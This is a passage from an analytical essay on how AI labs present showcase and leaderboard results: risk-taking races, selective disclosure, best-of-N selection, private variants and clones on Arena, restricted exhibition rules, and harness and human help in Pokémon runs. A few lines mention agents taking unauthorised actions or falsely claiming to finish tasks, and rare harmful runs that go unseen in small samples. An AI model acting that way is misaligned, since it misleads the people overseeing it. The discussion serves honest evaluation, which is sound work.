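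The theory of variance covers only the risk to the lab's own score. Many gambles with the score, such as trying a new route through Pokémon, endanger nobody. Safety suffers when a choice that makes the score less predictable also makes an accident more likely, as shortening the testing can.

A lab's interests and everyone else's can diverge, as in this example with invented numbers. Lab A is one unit behind, and winning is worth 100 more than losing. Entering a poorly understood system would raise the standard deviation of the score difference from 1 to 3, but it would also bring a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000, of which the lab would bear a third.

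The gamble adds 21 percentage points to lab A's chance of winning, which raises its expected winnings by 21. Lab A's expected share of the loss is 5% of 333, or about 17, so it takes the gamble. The expected loss to society is 50. Lab A's gain of 21 does not offset any of this, because lab B's expected winnings fall by the same amount.

Lab A would refuse the gamble if it had to bear more than 42% of the loss, or if the prize gap were below about 79. With the other numbers unchanged, the gamble is worthwhile only for a lab that is between about 0.7 and 2.9 units behind. The leader would refuse it even if the leader bore none of the loss from an accident, because the extra noise lowers the leader's chance of winning.

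A lab's wealth also affects its choice. A company worth 200 cannot pay 333, so its expected cost is at most 10, and it would take the same gamble from further behind. A large company with other profitable businesses has more to lose. Judging from this arithmetic alone, the most dangerous competitor in a showcase would probably be a small lab just behind the leaders, provided the prize for coming first is large.

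### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a race where moving faster is riskier. Participants played online in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2.

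The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved the risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. After seeing how people in these groups behaved, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the others.

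The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han ran because their planned tests had found nothing. The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe in the next round if their opponent had chosen Unsafe. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for this effect was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of switching by about 1.8. The estimate fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a mixed-effects model that gave each pair its own baseline.

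The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), in a regression that adjusts for the player's first-round choice. The coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113) without that adjustment and −0.286 (p = 0.064) in the mixed-effects model. All three estimates are negative, but only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

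The pattern also reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe. For them, the same regression implies that being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that does not separate players by their last moves, being ahead also went with more Unsafe play, though only weakly (0.106, p < 0.1). One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so those ahead include many who chose Unsafe all along, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is stronger than this evidence supports.

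The rules of the game also gave players who were behind a reason to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose had little to fear from another Unsafe move. A lab close to bankruptcy may be in a similar position, but a lab that loses a showcase can still face lawsuits over an accident. The game also involved no harm to outsiders, so it cannot show whether people would take more or less care if their mistakes hurt strangers.

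### Google's Bard demonstration

In early 2023 Google seemed to be behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its rapid growth led many people to ask whether chatbots would replace search engines. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. In an advertisement, a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had already taken such a picture in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile.

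News of the mistake spread on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. This was a flop in the sense used above, because Alphabet's own shareholders bore nearly all of the loss.

The wrong answer probably does not explain the whole fall. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February, and a Google event in Paris the next day disappointed many viewers. Investors may have been reacting to the threat to Google's search business as much as to the error. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including misstated figures from the clothing company Gap's financial results, but they attracted little attention until the following week.

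Some of the facts are consistent with Google having taken a deliberate risk. It announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, before outside testers had tried it. After the mistake came to light, Google said that it showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that a programme with outside testers was starting that week. A company that felt it was losing might reasonably have accepted a greater chance of embarrassment in return for a place in the public discussion.

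The error doesn't fit that explanation. A lab that seeks variance accepts a greater chance of failure in exchange for a greater chance of outstanding success. Google gained no such chance by leaving the answer unchecked, because it had chosen the example in advance and a correct fact about the telescope would have impressed viewers just as much. Even a company that wanted to gamble on an early announcement had good reason to check the advertisement first.

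Haste or carelessness is therefore the better explanation for the mistake, though the decision to announce Bard that week may still have been a gamble. To determine whether it was, we would need evidence of what Google's executives knew and expected. The distinction matters because a smaller reward for coming first would discourage gambles, whereas a fact-check would have caught this error.

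## What labs choose to show and what they leave out

Labs usually decide what their demonstrations contain, as Google did when it chose the question in its Bard advertisement. This lets them leave out results that would lower their rank. A well-known argument in economics implies that leaving them out shouldn't help, because the audience will notice what is missing and assume the worst.

### Why silence should give bad news away

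*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. A seller with a full box will say so, because that gets him the best price. Buyers who hear nothing can therefore rule out 100 apples, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too. The same reasoning continues down to an empty box, a process economists call unravelling. If a seller says he has at least six apples, buyers conclude that he has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

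If unravelling worked for AI models, everyone would assume that a lab that published its coding score but not its mathematics score had a model that was terrible at mathematics, so labs would publish all their scores.

The argument holds only if outsiders can easily check the claims. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify. A lab's claim to have the world's best model is equally vague. The audience must also know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) includes this condition in a course on how managers inform the stock market.

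Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied what happens when that condition fails. He wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In his model, a manager may have nothing to report, and outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding it.

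A small example shows how this protects bad results. Suppose a model's score on some test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the audience thinks there is a 75% chance that the lab has run the test. A lab that has run it will publish any score above some threshold t and hide the rest. The audience's estimate after silence must equal t, since a lab with exactly that score should not care whether it publishes. If p is the chance that the lab has run the test, the threshold works out as

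t = 100 · √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If the audience is 75% sure that a lab ran the test, the threshold below which labs stay silent is about 33. Half of the silent labs never ran the test and would score 50 on average, while the other half scored below 33, with an average of about 17. The audience cannot tell them apart, so it treats every silent lab as if it had scored 33. This helps the labs with bad results and is unfair to those that never ran the test. If the audience were 99% sure that the lab had run it, the threshold would fall to 9, and at 100% it would be zero, as in Grossman's argument.

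Grossman and Dye wrote about sellers and managers, but the uncertainty in Dye's model is also common in showcases. A lab that has never published a Pokémon run may have tried and failed, or may never have tried. When a lab does publish a result, outsiders may not know how many attempts it took, a problem Dye's model leaves out.

### The arithmetic of showing only the best

Best-of-N selection means making N attempts or variants and showing only the best one. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and their results differ only by luck. One lab reports the best of ten attempts, while its rival makes only one attempt and reports it. Each of the eleven results is equally likely to be the highest, and ten of them belong to the first lab, so it wins 10 times in 11.

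The table gives the chance of beating such a rival, and the average height of the best result if luck follows a normal distribution.

| Attempts | Average of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating an equal rival that makes one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

When a lab shows only the best of several attempts (best-of-N selection), most of the benefit comes from the first few. This can also help a trailing lab more than gambling on a risky approach. If good and bad luck are equally likely, a gamble cannot raise the lab's chance of winning above 50%, but hiding the bad luck can. If its model is one standard deviation worse than its rival's, the lab wins 24% of the time when both make one attempt, but 68% of the time when it alone can show the best of ten. If the rival also makes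 ten attempts, the weaker lab loses this advantage, and both labs have paid for nine extra attempts and published inflated scores.

None of this would mislead an audience that knew the number of attempts. It could subtract 1.54 standard deviations from a best-of-ten result and get a fair estimate of the model's average. That estimate would be more precise than one from a single random attempt, because the best of ten has only about 0.59 times the standard deviation of a single attempt. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, proved more generally that when noise is normal, the highest results from a larger sample are more useful to a decision-maker than the same number of random ones, though the opposite is true for some other kinds of noise.

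Showing only the best result does harm mainly when labs hide how many attempts they made. A result two standard deviations above average could be an excellent model's only attempt or the best of 27 attempts by an ordinary one. If audiences respond by discounting every result, they will be unfair to the labs that made only one attempt.

People may not discount selected evidence enough. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which one participant, playing a researcher, could choose which evidence to show another, who decided whether to approve the research. The researchers behaved roughly as theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. The experiment was not about AI, but most livestream viewers have even less practice at judging selected evidence than the evaluators had.

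### Inflated scores without any hidden attempts

Even if every lab enters one model and publishes the result, the winning score can be too high because the top-ranked model is likely to have benefited from luck, an effect called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this effect on 14 benchmarks. The method repeatedly draws random samples of a benchmark's tasks, reranks the models on each sample, and measures how far the new winner's score exceeds that model's score on the whole benchmark. That excess, adjusted for sample size, estimates how much luck inflated the published score.

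The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest comes from a test of instruction following with 50 tasks, and the smallest from a benchmark with 988. The study checked its method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winners' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A lead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, can mean little. In a snapshot of 173 models from February 2026, two tied for first with 79.2%, or 78.3% after correcting for an estimated 0.9 points of inflation. The leading tier, meaning the models that the test cannot clearly separate from the leaders, contained 13 models. During 2025 the record rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Some announcements that a new model had taken first place may therefore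 have reflected luck.

Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks. The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for labs testing many variants and submitting the best one, so the true overstatement could be larger.

### Private variants on Arena

The strongest evidence that labs test many variants comes from Arena, where they could test them privately and release only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the anonymous models on the platform between January and March 2025 and traced them to their developers. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

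The leaderboard's history also suggests that labs were already testing several models at once in November 2024. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November, a new version of ChatGPT overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. A lab is unlikely to finish two leading models in one week if it tests only one at a time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. LMArena disputed several of the study's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Labs could still use this access unequally, since a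 large lab has more variants to test and more staff to follow the leaderboard's rules.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the higher figures combine the gain from picking a variant that really is better, which is part of a leaderboard's purpose, with the gain from picking a lucky one, which is an error.

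The distinction is sound, but 11 points is not trivial. The 1st and 20th models on the 2026 leaderboard that Hays and colleagues describe were only about 56 points apart, so 11 points would move a model three or four places near the top.

The experiment with identical copies supports both sides. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a gap of 17 or more should appear about a quarter of the time. LMArena was right that this was ordinary statistical noise, but the noise was enough to move a model past four competitors, which is why extra entries are valuable.

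### What fresh votes remove

Suppose the true quality of a lab's variants has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 17 points above the average variant. If Arena then discards the old votes and collects new ones, that score will fall by about 3 points on average, because luck contributed those points. The other 14 points will remain because the lab found a better variant.

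Those 14 points are an improvement only in what Arena's voters reward. If voters like long or flattering answers, a lab that tests many variants will pick the longest or most flattering one, and new votes from similar people will favor it too.

The variant that wins votes may not be the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta's "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd, a difference that more votes on the experimental version could not have revealed.

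Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated on 30 April, requires a developer who wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once testing of a publicly available model begins, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score. If Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release.

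Those later votes remove all of the luck only if Arena leaves the earlier, private votes out of the ranking. If a lucky variant gained 11 points from 3,000 private votes and Arena added 2,000 new votes to them, the variant would keep nearly 7 of those points. Arena has excluded earlier votes at least once. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The entry gives no reason.

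*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and cap the number a developer could test at once, perhaps at three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a more recent version of the rules, contains neither measure. Developers may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Testing unreleased models is common. By the time the platform had evaluated a little over 400 public models, it had also run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

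### Clones and a rule that makes them useless

A lab can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publicly entering several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If n labs have equally good models and one lab enters k copies while the others enter one each, that lab's chance of coming first is k/(k + n − 1). With ten copies and a single rival, the chance is 10 in 11, the same as before.

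A copy also changes the competition for the other models, which are now also compared with it. This can help or hurt the lab that entered the copy. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and votes, this effect becomes too small to matter, and any lab with a realistic but uncertain chance of winning gains from another copy.

They also ran simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models at the top gained little because they had few places left to climb, so cloning is more useful for getting near the front than for defending first place.

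Hays and colleagues proposed a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the incentive to enter extra copies of a model. Each lab must rank its own models, and no model may receive a higher score than any that its lab ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two identical copies that, by chance, score 1052 and 1069. If the lab ranked the lower-scoring copy first, the rule reduces the other copy's score to 1052. If it ranked the higher-scoring copy first, that copy keeps its 1069. The lab cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so on average its best score is no higher than if it had entered only one.

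The rule almost eliminated gains from cloning in the simulations. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless labs were very bad at ranking their own models. But a lab can have a reason to misreport how its models rank. If its second-best model could win the leaderboard for open-weight models, the lab may rank that model above a better closed one so that a bad score for the closed model cannot lower the open model's position.

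A lab could also get around the rule by entering copies one at a time and ranking each new copy above the previous ones until one scored well by chance. The rule applies only to models that a lab enters publicly, so it doesn't cover variants that the lab tested in private and withdrew.

Labs and outsiders can also distort a ranking by influencing who votes, what they ask and which competing models appear. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) estimates from public Arena data that these methods together could raise a model by as many as 45 places. The estimate does not show that any lab has used them.

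### Choosing the conditions

Livestreams and exhibition matches have no voting system to exploit, but the developer often chooses the rules of play. This is also a form of selection, because the public sees the system play under conditions in which the developer expects it to do well.

OpenAI's work on the game Dota 2 shows how much the conditions of a showcase can matter. In a normal match, two teams of five each choose their characters, called heroes, from a pool of more than 100. OpenAI started with a much simpler version, in which one player faced another and both used the same hero. Its bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in this format in August 2017. Other players soon beat the bot with tactics it had not learned to handle. One tactic was to lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map while the bot's defences fell.

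The five-player system, OpenAI Five, appeared in June 2018. At first both teams had to use the same five heroes, and the rules banned several items and important parts of normal play. OpenAI lifted many of these restrictions over the summer and expanded the pool to 18 heroes. That August the system won its first two games against a team of strong players and commentators, then lost the third, for which the audience had chosen its heroes. Later that month it lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the game's world championship.

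In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, at Dota 2 by two games to none. Teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. A team can choose five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, compared with about 168 million ways from all 117. Most of the line-ups from the full pool would be poor choices, but the match still tested only a small part of the game.

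OpenAI then let the public play against the system for several days under similar restrictions. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. If it had the same 0.6% chance of losing each game, it would have lost a game in only about one in 80 two-game matches, so open play against thousands of people was much better than an exhibition at finding weaknesses. The public games also confirmed that the victory over OG was not a fluke, but they could not show how the system would have played with the other 100 heroes.

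DeepMind's AlphaStar went through a similar process in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players manage an economy and an army. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none, in private matches the month before. All the games used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not the race TLO normally played. The professionals faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so they had little chance to learn and exploit an opponent's habits.

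In the December matches, AlphaStar also had a wider view than its human opponents. It could see all of its own units, and every enemy unit in their sight, at once, while a human player had to move the camera to see different parts of the map. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals. But in some battles it briefly exceeded 1,000 actions per minute, with a precision that no human could match. Many viewers concluded that it had won those battles through unit control more than strategy.

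During the January broadcast, MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, and he won. He repeatedly sent a small force to attack its base, and AlphaStar kept pulling its whole army back to defend. He may have won because of the camera requirement, because this version had trained for only seven days, or because he had already played five games against other versions, and one game is not enough to tell which.

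DeepMind later ran a much more informative test, with many opponents and conditions closer to those that humans face. In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public European server with all three races, using a camera view and limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. Its final versions won about two-thirds of their 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The result was remarkable but weaker than "ten games to none against professionals" had suggested.

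The proposed League of Legends match between Grok 5 and T1 seems to take account of these complaints. Elon Musk said Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with eyesight no better than a normal person's, and would react and click no faster than a person. His conditions did not cover how many games the teams would play, which characters they could use, or whether T1 could practise against the system beforehand. Arena had not listed Grok 5 by late October 2026, when its newest Grok language model was Grok 4.7, so the match had probably not taken place by then.

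### How selection affects safety

Labs can make a system look more reliable than it is by showing only its successes. Suppose an AI agent completes a difficult task in one attempt out of ten. A lab that makes 27 attempts has a 94% chance of getting at least one success to show, and viewers will see only that success. A company that uses the agent for the same task should expect it to fail nine times out of ten.

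Showcases can also lead people to underestimate a system. Someone who saw OpenAI Five lose in August 2018 might have dismissed it, yet it beat the world champions eight months later. Even an honestly reported average can mislead when the concern is misuse. If a model succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of attempts, it will probably fail in a single test, but a criminal who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Assessing danger therefore often requires looking at the best of many attempts, even though the average is the right measure for ranking models fairly.

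Selection matters most for rare failures. An agent that does something harmful in 1% of its runs will do nothing harmful in ten randomly chosen runs about 90% of the time, so ten clean runs are weak evidence of safety, and hardly evidence at all if the lab chose which runs to show. Dye's reasoning also applies to tests for dangerous behaviour. When a lab publishes no result, outsiders cannot tell whether its model failed a test or nobody ran one, so a lab with a bad result can pass for one that never tested.

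One remedy is to have someone other than the lab record the failures. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which scores agents on signs of trouble in real users' sessions, such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A lab cannot remove an embarrassing session from that record, but it still decides which model to enter, and any failures in the variants it withdrew beforehand remain private.

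## How developers help their systems during a showcase

A developer who is unhappy with a run doesn't have to hide it, because there is often time to improve it while it is still going on. TechRadar called Gemini a "Pokémon Master" when it finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but the model had not done it alone. It had a harness around it, and an engineer kept changing that harness during the run. A showcase measures all of this together:

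measured performance = model's ability + help from the harness + help from people + noise.

Both kinds of help are forms of effort, but adding them up is a simplification because the same tool can help one model far more than another. The audience sees only the combined result and tends to give the model credit for all of it.

### From fixed tools to restarts

The mildest help is a fixed set of tools that the model has from the start, such as a file for notes or a program that finds routes. A developer can also have the harness read the game's memory and describe the situation in text, including where the character is standing and which squares it can walk on. The model then doesn't have to work these things out from the picture.

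An intervention is any change a person makes to the model, harness, prompt or run after a showcase has begun, in order to affect its result. Neither of the above qualifies. Rewriting the prompt because the model keeps making the same mistake is an intervention, and so is giving the model a direct hint about where to go next. The most drastic intervention is restarting the run, which amounts to best-of-N selection if nobody counts the abandoned attempts.

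This order is only a rough guide to how much each kind of help matters. For example, a fixed tool that can find a way through any maze may help a system more than a dozen hints.

It can also be hard to tell how much help a model gets. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reviewed nine of the better-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon. Some developers said their model saw only the screen, although their harness also gave it coordinates from the game's memory. One harness never passed the screenshot to the model. Only one of the nine gave the model only screenshots, and its runs ended after 100 turns because it had no way to store memories.

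### The Pokémon runs of 2025

The main public runs differed in both their results and the help that the models had.

| Model and game | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red (2025) | Game-state text, navigation tool, notes, a second Claude as critic | Three badges after more than 200,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run (May 2025) | Game-state text, map, specialised sub-agents, changes during the run | Finished in 813 hours |
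| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run (June 2025) | The finished harness, with no changes during the run | Finished in 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5, Red (August 2025) | A different harness again | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Red (2026) | A changed version of the Claude harness | Stuck in the last cave for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red (May 2026) | Zoom tool and saved screenshots, but no critic | Finished |
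| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (June 2026) | Screenshots only | Finished; Anthropic did not publish the time or cost |

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the Claude stream, uses Pokémon to find out what each new model is like. He told Engadget in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet "you could squint and see signs of life". Earlier models never dropped a wrong assumption, while this one did after some hours.

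Joel Zhang, known on his channel as Joel Z, started the Gemini stream on 28 March 2025. He was building the harness in public, so he changed it whenever Gemini had trouble. In mid-April, for example, he added a pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini instructed to plan routes. It solved a maze where the first copy had been lost.

On his information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon, Zhang denied that this was cheating. He wrote that his changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints, except when he told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. But the line between general help and a hint is not sharp. While Gemini was lost in the maze, Zhang also told it to stay on that floor and solve it, and Gemini left anyway.

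The second run began on 22 May with a fixed harness. Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system made progress impossible, in which case he would fix the problem and start over. Gemini finished in half the time of the first run and took about 37,000 actions, down from roughly 106,500.

The second run used a newer version of Gemini, and with only one run of each kind, luck may account for some of the difference. The difference therefore does not measure how much Zhang's changes helped. But the second run did show that Gemini could finish the game without a person making changes during the run, once a person had built the right harness.

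According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini struggled to make sense of the Game Boy's screen, so the harness translated the necessary information into text. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images altogether, and Gemini played about as well without them. The runs were therefore very weak evidence that Gemini could interpret the screen, though they were good evidence that it could pursue a goal for hundreds of hours. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al., 2026), a later paper that Zhang co-wrote, attributes the Gemini victories to repeated refinement of the harness with a human in the loop.

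Zhang never presented the streams as a fair comparison. He explained that he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with better tools. Google's staff were the ones who promoted the result, and the company got publicity from the comparison. The help Gemini received was not secret. Google's technical report identifies the run in which Zhang made changes, and some news articles covered the help in detail, including The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*.

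OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025, in about half the time that the company's earlier model o3 had needed, TechRadar reported. Its 6,470 steps can't be compared directly with Gemini's 37,000 actions, because one step can contain a single button press or a long series of them. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such runs also used different games and measures of success, which made meaningful comparison impossible. They cite Gemini 3 Pro, which completed a game in 173 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which reached the last cave in another run.

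### Later runs with less help

Claude's later attempts are easier to compare because they all used versions of Hershey's harness. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes them in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in an office building because it thought items on the floor were worthless, when one of them was the key card it needed. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion, unable to work out which switches opened which doors. After roughly 200,000 steps in all, it reached Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches, but it could not see the switches.

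Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the stream started again with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, but it too failed to recognise the switches and stayed there for months.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably wasn't what solved that problem, though it seemed designed for it. But the new harness also let the model press more buttons in a single step, which makes its step count hard to compare with earlier ones. Other changes weakened the harness, such as removing the second Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody ran the older models with the new harness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.7 itself.

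Zhang also reduced the help that Gemini received. Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished Pokémon Blue without the map, the ready-made sub-agents or the data showing which squares it could walk on. It could still write its own programs to find routes.

Anthropic went furthest in reducing this help when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model saw only raw screenshots, with no map, navigation aid or extra game information. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with more help.

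Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts. The blogger who had reviewed the nine harnesses therefore built another in about 800 lines of code and let Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of the game. The model had only screenshots, buttons and its own notes, and the game kept running while it thought. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This single attempt covered only the start of the game, but it confirms that Fable 5 can make progress from screenshots alone.

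The model's reasoning also showed that it remembered the game, a kind of help that no change to the harness can remove. Fable 5 wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander before the rival did. About 141 turns before the game gave it an errand, it noted which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. The prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. FireRed is decades old and walkthroughs are all over the internet, so winning it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar game.

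### A model with a guide and a coach

Jev, the decision model that finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, had much more help. It had a written guide to where to go next, a pathfinder for the routes, and coaching from Claude Opus 5 when it reached a dead end. Jev picks from a list of options and is not a language model. Viewers could see the odds it assigned to each option. Downing reported that it finished in under a week and contrasted this with chatbots that had stalled for months.

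The comparison is unfair to the chatbots, which had to decide for themselves where to go. Jev also needed one of them to get past its dead ends. The run shows that a simple decision-maker can finish the game when other parts of the system supply the plan, which is interesting but not what the comparison suggests.

Jev's developer, Mathiesen, was open about all of this. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, on his site, he tells visitors that Jev knew where to go only because it had a guide. The next lines advertise an assistant from his company, Frigade, that guides people through software, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise the help.

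### Separating the model from the harness

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, tried to measure the model and the harness separately. Karten and colleagues describe each system along five dimensions:

- how the harness represents the state of the game
- which tools the model can use
- how it stores memories
- what feedback it gets on its play
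- whether anyone has trained the model specifically for the game.

In the part of the competition most like the livestreams, systems played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, a stretch with 15 milestones. An average human player finishes this stretch in 1 hour 22 minutes.

Leading models without a harness made effectively no progress. They wandered around, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in conversations. Models also did badly with general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, because they lost track of what they had already done. Some of the same models finished the game when they used a harness built for it. Anyone who tests a model without a suitable harness can therefore badly underestimate what it will do once somebody builds one.

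Karten and colleagues then gave five models the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone too, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. The model therefore matters a great deal even with the same harness, and so does luck, given how widely Sonnet's times varied.

Even these results depend on what the organisers chose to measure. The game kept running while a model computed its next action, which favoured fast models. Gemini 3 Flash used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner. The winner among the 22 teams took 40 minutes and 1,608 steps, while the team that used the fewest steps, 649, came fifth.

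A shared harness may also suit one model better than another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on several benchmarks and found that changing the harness could reverse the order of the models within a single benchmark. A lab that chooses the shared harness may therefore have an advantage.

When models are tested under the same conditions, a comparison can at least show how quickly each one progresses, as well as whether it finishes. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of Pokémon Blue several models needed to win the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000, GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000. Kimi K3 did not get that far. A livestream that reported only badges would not have shown the differences among the first three. The human record is about 40,000 frames, so the best model took about four times as long.

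### Deep Blue and the disputed second game

People were arguing about human help long before language models. When Deep Blue played world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, the rules allowed IBM's engineers and their grandmaster advisers to change the program between games but not during them.

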